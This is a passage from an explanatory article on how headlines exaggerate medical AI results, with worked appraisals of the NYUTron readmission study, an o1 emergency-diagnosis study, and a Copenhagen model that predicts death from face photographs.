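Some studies compare a model with clinicians, but on a different outcome from the one in the news. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a language model trained on 7.25 million clinical notes from NYU Langone hospitals in New York. The researchers adapted it to five tasks, including predicting death during a hospital stay and readmission within 30 days of discharge.

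NYUTron predicted death with an AUROC of 0.949. The study compared it with a model built from decision trees and had no physicians predict death. The tree-based model used the kinds of patient data that go into APACHE and a similar intensive care score.

Six physicians predicted readmission from the discharge summaries of 20 patients, 11 of whom had come back within 30 days. The median physician identified half of the 11, while NYUTron identified nine. Both had a median false alarm rate of one in nine. NYUTron's lead is therefore three or four patients, and an exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate of nine out of 11 is 48% to 98%. Jiang and colleagues fairly claim only that the model was "competitive with a small group of physicians".

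The test also slightly favoured NYUTron. The 20 cases came from a random split of the records, on which the model's AUROC was 0.84. Its AUROC was 0.80 on later patients, who are more like those a hospital would use the model on.

Freethink, a technology news site, correctly reported that the physicians had predicted readmission, but it gave their "median accuracy" as 62.8% and the AI's as 77.8%. These figures are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value:

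F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP and FP are true and false positives, as in the formula for net benefit, and FN is the number of missed cases. The F1 score ignores patients the model correctly predicted would not be readmitted, so it isn't the share of correct predictions. With nine readmissions found, two missed and one false alarm, NYUTron would have been right for 17 of the 20 patients, or 85%, and its F1 score would have been 86%. The published 77.8% matches neither figure, perhaps because the researchers took separate medians over several runs.

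Freethink also wrote that NYUTron correctly identified 85% of the patients who would die in hospital, and introduced the six physicians in the next paragraph. A hurried reader or headline writer could easily combine the two and conclude that the AI had beaten physicians at predicting death. The study doesn't support that conclusion, because the physicians made no predictions about which patients would die.

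Even for readmission, one physician did better than the AI. Freethink quotes Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, as saying, "The most senior physician, who's actually a very famous physician, he had superhuman performance." With only 20 cases, the best of six participants may have been partly lucky. Still, "AI beats doctors" would be true of the typical participant but not of all six.

### Two physicians and 76 emergency patients

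A widely reported study from April 2026 tested diagnosis rather than prognosis. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series of language models. Most headlines came from one experiment, which used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

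Two senior physicians and the o1 model read each record as it stood at three points in time and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from a person. The table shows how many of the 76 patients had the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, on each list.

| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
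| On arrival | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| After an emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

This comparison was fairer than many between doctors and mortality models. Both sides had the same patients, the same text and the same form of answer, and the scorers could almost never tell which side an answer came from. The researchers found significant differences at the first two moments but not on admission. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time, so the individual percentages are somewhat uncertain.

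The model had its largest lead in another experiment, on managing five patients described in writing. Its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians who had used their normal reference sources in an earlier study.

The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The journal version has a more careful title, without "superhuman", but its abstract still states that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". But in a set of six diagnostic cases, the model's lead over physicians with normal resources was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 41), and Brodeur and colleagues describe the performance as comparable.

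### What the coverage changed

Both physicians in the emergency experiment specialised in internal medicine, so the study did not test emergency doctors. It did not test emergency decisions either. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the press release's opening claim that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions" "too optimistic". Carneiro's comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, which collects specialists' views for journalists. Carneiro otherwise praised the paper and thought that the authors and the release had been careful not to claim that the model was safe for real care.

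Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* says the test took place "in a live clinical setting" and proved that the model could conduct triage. Triage means deciding which patients need attention first, but the model only listed diagnoses. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients* made clear that the experiment did not affect anyone's care.

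Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, correctly reported in Fortune that the two physicians practised internal medicine. However, the headline ends with the quotation "We're already at the ceiling", which Peter Brodeur had said about multiple-choice tests, on which models now score close to 100%. In the emergency experiment, the model's list did not include the correct diagnosis for a third of patients on arrival.

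Mistakes in coverage can also favour the doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) compared the model's 67% with 55% "for physicians", but 55% was the score of the better of two physicians, and the other scored 50%.

Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, made the most detailed criticism in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things. Panthagani points out that emergency doctors deliberately list conditions that could kill the patient, even when something milder is more likely. If they can name only five, their lists may miss the final diagnosis more often and still be safer. A better test would count how often each side missed a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues did something like this with written teaching cases and found no significant difference between the model and physicians.

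Panthagani also notes that the model no longer had a clear lead at admission, when internal medicine doctors normally take over. That fits the view that the researchers tested the wrong specialists. But more test results and notes were also available by then, which would narrow the gap whatever the doctors' specialty. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't include emergency doctors.

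According to Panthagani, NPR changed its headline and issued a correction, and TechCrunch changed its headline and added some of this criticism.

Other specialists thought well of the research. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build another medical AI model, called the evaluation "exemplary" in the Science Media Centre's collection. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepted that the gap on arrival was real, but objected that the researchers had not examined which patients the model failed.

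Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, was also more cautious than the headlines. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the results do not mean "that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". He sees the model as a second set of eyes that might catch errors. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and has since replaced it with much stronger models, so the study probably understates what current AI can do with such records. The study still can't show how emergency doctors would compare.

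### Where exaggeration enters

People often blame journalists for exaggerated health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, checked whether this blame is deserved by comparing 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper, so any spin already in the paper did not count.

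| Kind of exaggeration | Releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These rates imply that roughly 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the type of exaggeration, followed a release with the same fault. In the rest, journalists added the exaggeration. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the stories. A press officer and a reporter might independently make the same mistake if the paper is easy to overstate.

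Press officers may fear that a cautious release will attract no coverage. Sumner and colleagues found little support for this. Of the releases that exaggerated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Releases with a caveat about cause led to news stories more often than those without one (69% against 51%), but this difference was also just short of statistical significance. The researchers could not tell how the same release would have done with different wording, because the exaggerated and careful releases may have described studies that were not equally newsworthy.

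Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis with research from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019). They again found that news was more likely to be exaggerated when the press release was. The title of a follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), gives some reason for optimism, although a fall in overstatements after the original study doesn't prove that the study caused it.

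None of this research counted how often institutions write "doctors" in a press release when the study compared the model with a risk score. But the coronary artery disease and surgery studies fit the pattern, because in both cases the institution put "doctors" in the headline of its own release. Reporters who repeated the word were trusting a source that should have known it was wrong.

### In defence of press officers and reporters

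A headline has room for perhaps a dozen words, and "doctors" is shorter and clearer than "the Revised Cardiac Risk Index". Doctors use that index, so "better than doctors" may have begun as shorthand for "better than the tool doctors use". Sumner and colleagues report that scientists help draft most university press releases and approve them before they go out, and conclude that scientists bear most of the responsibility for exaggeration.

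The articles often gave the correct information a few lines below the headline. Health Exec named the expert-designed models in its first sentence, Angelo identified the physicians' specialty, and Harvard Magazine quoted the researchers at length on the limits of their work.

But the caveats don't always correct the error. Smithsonian magazine added a second sentence to its headline, "That Doesn't Mean Computers Will Replace Clinicians". The caveat is sensible, but a reader could accept it and still believe that the AI had beaten emergency doctors. A more useful headline for the same study, listed in Harvard Medical School's *AIM in the News*, describes AI as good enough at diagnosing complex cases "To Warrant Clinical Testing". It shows how far the evidence goes and makes no claim about doctors.

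### Two headlines rewritten

The Johns Hopkins study appeared on one news site under the headline "AI Predicts Complications From Surgery Better Than Doctors". Only the ending needs to change:

**AI Predicts Complications From Surgery Better Than Standard Risk Score**

This headline is two words longer and names what the AI was actually compared with. The first sentence of the story could then give the size of the improvement and its drawback: "In past records from a Boston hospital, the AI flagged 56 of every 66 patients who had a serious complication, compared with 34 for the score, but it also raised more false alarms."

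ITPro's "An AI is better at diagnosing heart disease than a doctor" needs a new task as well as a new comparator:

**AI Slightly Better Than Experts' Formula at Predicting Heart Patients' Deaths**

Both versions have 11 words. A strict editor might replace "AI" with "automated model", since the best-performing model was a form of regression. The word "slightly" may lose the story some readers, but a gain of 8 pairs in 1,000 is too small to justify omitting it.

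## One new claim appraised from headline to verdict

The Copenhagen model mentioned earlier, which predicts death from photographs of patients' faces, appeared in Nature Communications in November 2026. The researchers used nearly 28,000 photographs from the emergency department of Herlev Hospital. The reported 34% improvement on an early warning score comes from the University of Copenhagen's press release, which Techkoll's *Köpenhamnsforskare har tränat AI som bedömer dödsrisk utifrån ett ansiktsfoto* (2026) summarises in Swedish.

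News coverage has enough detail to complete some of the checks. For the others, it at least shows which figures to look for in the paper.

### No doctor in the comparison

*Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the researchers compared the model with standard risk scores based on vital signs, blood chemistry and triage category. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, more cautiously reports that the model did better than some of these measures. None of the coverage describes a doctor predicting who would die, so the reported results only support a claim about how the model compares with risk scores.

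Pearson's article nevertheless has the subheading "AI sees things clinicians can't". But the study's senior author, Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, says in IT之家's *丹麦最新研究* (2026) that experienced doctors can often tell at a glance that a patient is seriously ill, and that the model puts numbers on signals many of them already recognise. If so, doctors may already be worried about many of the patients the model flags. 凤凰网 points out that the study leaves this largely unanswered.

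Other studies give a rough idea of how doctors might have done. Harvard's *New AI tool predicts biological age by looking at a face* (2025) describes an earlier study of cancer patients, which included ten clinicians and found that physicians' visual judgement did not predict short-term life expectancy very well. In the MARS-ED trial, emergency doctors' answers to three questions had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76 for death within 31 days. The Copenhagen model's AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.77, but the patients were different, so we can't tell from this whether the model would have beaten the doctors at Herlev.

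### When staff took the photographs

Most reports say that staff photographed patients at admission. That would make the model a possible tool for triage, and Pearson's article begins with emergency physicians triaging patients. But MATR's *AI Predicts Patient Mortality Using Smartphone Photos with High Accuracy* (2026), which summarises a New Atlas article, says that most photographs were taken about six days after admission. 凤凰网 adds that, according to the preprint, some may date from up to 30 days after admission.

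The delay affects which patients the study covers. A patient who died on the first night or went home the next morning can't appear in a photograph from day six. The results therefore apply mainly to people who were still in hospital several days later, whose median age was 73, according to 凤凰网. Emergency staff have to make decisions about everyone who arrives, including the very sick and the barely ill.

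It also affects whether the comparison with the early warning score was fair. If the researchers used a score from arrival and a photograph from day six, the model had several more days of information. A fair test would use the score recorded closest to the photograph and count the days to death from the same moment for both. The coverage leaves out which score the researchers used.

It is also unclear why only some patients were photographed. Techkoll reports that staff sometimes photograph patients when the department is busy, to avoid mixing them up. Staff may do this more often for people who are confused or can't give their name. If so, these patients make up a larger share of the study than of the department, and the results may not hold for the department's other patients.

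A photograph can also show treatment that doctors have already started. Hole (2026) reports in *Ett bilde avslører risikoen for død* that, for the highest-risk patients, the model relied mainly on the areas around the nose and forehead. Oxygen tubes often sit just under the nose, so if any were visible, the model could have learned to recognise a treatment that a doctor had ordered because the patient was ill. The researchers could test this possibility by comparing results for photographs with and without visible equipment.

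MATR also reports that accuracy fell significantly when the researchers hid patients' eyes from the model. Closed or half-closed eyes may mean that a patient is drowsy, and the early warning score already includes level of consciousness, so some of the information the model uses may duplicate the score.

### What "34% better" could mean

The reports differ on how far ahead the model predicts death. Techkoll, IT之家 and РИА Новости's *Ученые разработали ИИ, способный оценивать риск смерти пациента по фото* (2026) give one day, one week and one month, which come from the university. Pearson and 凤凰网 give three days and 30 days. Both sets could be right if the researchers tried several horizons and focused on two in the paper. The 34% figure refers only to "early" death, so it could apply to any of the shorter horizons.

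According to 凤凰网, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 for death within three days and 0.77 for death within 30 days. These figures rule out some readings of the 34%, such as any that would require the model's AUROC to be 0.94. The next table uses them to calculate what the early warning score's AUROC would have been.

| If "34% better" means | Score's AUROC, 3 days | Score's AUROC, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
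| An AUROC 34% higher | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| A lead over guessing 34% larger | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 34% fewer pairs in the wrong order | 0.70 | 0.65 |

At three days, the model's lead could therefore be from about 76 to 203 pairs in 1,000. In MARS-ED, three standard scores had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75 for death within 31 days, which fits the second and third rows better than the first. But scores can perform much worse in some groups of patients than in others, so the first row is still possible.

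The coverage gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of deaths. If 100 patients in the test group died within three days, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 would be roughly 0.75 to 0.85.

The New Atlas article *A photograph of your face could hide clues of an early death* (McRae, 2026) makes the most modest claim, that the model outperformed "blind guesses". That is true, but ranking patients by age would almost certainly do so too.

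### How much of the advantage is age?

The early warning score is based on vital signs, and the reports don't list age among its inputs. A woman of 35 and a woman of 90 with the same vital signs get the same score, although the older woman is much more likely to die within a month.

A photograph shows roughly how old someone is. FAHR-Face, another project using face photographs, includes a model that estimates age with an average error of about 5.1 years, according to 凤凰网. The Copenhagen model could therefore have gained an advantage over the score by learning to estimate age, without detecting any sign of illness. The hospital could get the same advantage from the patient's date of birth, which it already has.

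How well would age and the score do together? Suppose that both follow bell curves, and that they are unrelated among patients who die and among patients who survive. Then

z² = z₁² + z₂²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the AUROCs of age and the score, and z is the AUROC of the two combined, each converted to a position on the standard bell curve. An AUROC of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.70 becomes 0.52. The table covers three possible AUROCs for age, assuming the score has an AUROC of 0.70 for death within 30 days.

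| AUROC of age alone | Age and score combined | Face model's lead, in pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 50 |
| 0.65 | 0.74 | 28 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0 |

If age alone had an AUROC of 0.70, adding it to the score would be enough to match the photograph. That is plausible, since age alone reached 0.74 in the study of coronary artery disease, although that study followed people for years. The table is only a rough guide, because age and vital signs are probably somewhat related and the score's AUROC is an assumption.

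The photograph could still be useful even if the result were a tie, because it might contain information that neither age nor the score does. IT之家 reports that the model was particularly good at recognising heart disease, chronic lung disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and that it picked up general signs of frailty. All of these become more common with age, so a model given only age would also recognise them to some extent. But two 80-year-olds can look very different, and doctors have good reason to worry more about the one who looks frail.

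MATR also says that adding the photographs to clinical data improved predictions. This is the right kind of test, but it answers the question only if the clinical data included age, and MATR doesn't say whether they did.

A direct answer would come from comparing two regressions:

logit(risk) = b₀ + f(age) + b₁ × early warning score

logit(risk) = b₀ + f(age) + b₁ × early warning score + b₂ × face score

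The curve f lets risk rise faster at some ages than at others. The researchers should fit both regressions to patients whose photographs were not used to train the face model, then test both on a third group. The difference between the two AUROCs, with its confidence interval, would show how much the photograph improves the ranking of patients when staff already know their age and vital signs.

A simpler check, which needs no regression, is to pair each patient who died with survivors of about the same age and count how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. If the model had learned only age, it would be right in about half the pairs.

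### The low-risk patients with 13 times the risk

The most striking claim is that, among patients staff had rated as low-risk, the model identified a group with more than 13 times the risk of death. Indra Heckenbach, the study's first author, said that the model seems to find patients the current system misses, and that staff could watch them more closely or examine them further.

Hole reports that, among patients with an early warning score of zero, 14.9% of those in the model's highest risk group died within 30 days, compared with 1.3% of those in its lowest.

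Dividing 14.9 by 1.3 gives 11.5, not 13. The odds of death, which compare deaths with survivors, differ by a factor of 13.3:

(14.9 / 85.1) / (1.3 / 98.7) = 13.3

So the university probably presented an odds ratio as a ratio of risks in its press release, though the figure could also come from a slightly different analysis. The difference is small here, and the absolute gap is large either way.

It is less clear that staff had "missed" these patients. A score of zero means the patient's vital signs were normal, not that a doctor had examined the patient and expected them to live. A doctor who knows a patient has advanced cancer may still expect them to die despite normal vital signs. Early warning scores are also meant to show whether a patient is getting worse now, so a score of zero was not necessarily wrong for a patient who died three weeks later.

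Age could also explain much of this gap, because everyone in both groups had the same score. In the general population, death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age. If that held for these patients, the highest-risk group would have to be about 28 years older than the lowest, on average, to produce an 11.5-fold difference. Average ages of, say, 57 and 85 are quite possible in a hospital where the median patient is 73. However, risk probably rises less steeply with age among people already ill enough to be in hospital. If it doubled every 12 years, the groups would have to differ by 42 years, and age would be unlikely to explain the whole gap. The average age of each group would help settle this.

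Extra monitoring for the highest-risk group might still be reasonable. About six patients in that group survived for each one who died, which is an acceptable number of false alarms if the only consequence is that a nurse checks more often.

### Later patients, celebrities and cancer patients

Hole reports that the researchers trained the model on photographs from before 2021 and tested it on newer ones from other patients. This is a stronger test than a random split, but every patient came from Herlev, so it was not an external validation.

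The researchers also tried the model on Wikipedia photographs of celebrities who had died. РИА Новости says that the model correctly estimated their risk of dying soon. MATR more cautiously reports a link with longer-term survival and says its implications are uncertain. Because everyone in this test had died, it can show only who died sooner after being photographed. Someone photographed at 85 will usually have fewer years left than someone photographed at 45, so age may again explain much of the result. The test provides very little evidence about how the model would perform on emergency patients in another hospital.

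The team plans to test the model at several hospitals, using photographs taken on arrival, with a wider range of skin tones and lighting. IT之家 reports that the model uses skin colour and complexion, so it may misread paleness in patients with darker skin than most people at Herlev, or under different lighting.

The published death rates don't settle whether the model is well calibrated, because a reader also needs the average predicted risk in each group.

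FAHR-Face did have an external test. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, published the study in The Lancet Digital Health in October 2026. According to 凤凰网, they studied 38,183 American cancer patients and tested the model on another 4,892 in the Netherlands. In the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 52.5% died within 90 days, compared with 2.1% in the lowest tenth.

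Those two rates differ by a factor of 25, yet 凤凰网 reports that patients in the model's highest-risk quarter had only 3.23 times the risk of those in the lowest. Comparing more extreme groups gives a larger ratio, and using a different period or adjusting for other facts about the patients can too. A figure like "13 times" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers formed the groups. Nearly half of the patients in FAHR-Face's highest-risk tenth were still alive after 90 days, so even being placed in that group would be a poor reason to stop treating someone.

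FAHR-Face has the same main gap as the Copenhagen model. Independent experts told the Science Media Centre that research had not yet shown how much useful information it adds to doctors' overall assessment of a patient. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that neither study shows that patients do better when doctors change treatment because of a face score.

### From the paper to the headlines

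Heckenbach and colleagues make a more limited claim than much of the coverage. In the passages Pearson quotes, they write that face scores "would complement existing triage and early-warning score systems" and that they do not see the scores as standalone tools. They also call for prospective studies. The university's release also said the tool would complement doctors, but its most quotable figure was the 34%.

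Some reports added mistakes. IT之家 says that the model can estimate when a patient will die, but the model gives only the risk of death within fixed periods. Techkoll and IT之家 both say that the early warning score runs from one to seven, which can't be right if some patients scored zero. РИА Новости says that the score uses six or seven vital signs, so someone may have confused the number of measurements with the range of the score.

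### Verdict

At one Danish hospital, a model that used only a photograph of the face ranked patients' risk of death moderately well, and it found large differences in risk among patients with normal vital signs. The reported results don't show that it predicts death better than doctors, or that it works when patients first arrive or in other hospitals. They also don't show how much it improves predictions based on a patient's age and early warning score. A fair headline would be "AI Ranks Patients' Risk of Death From Photos Better Than Vital-Signs Score".
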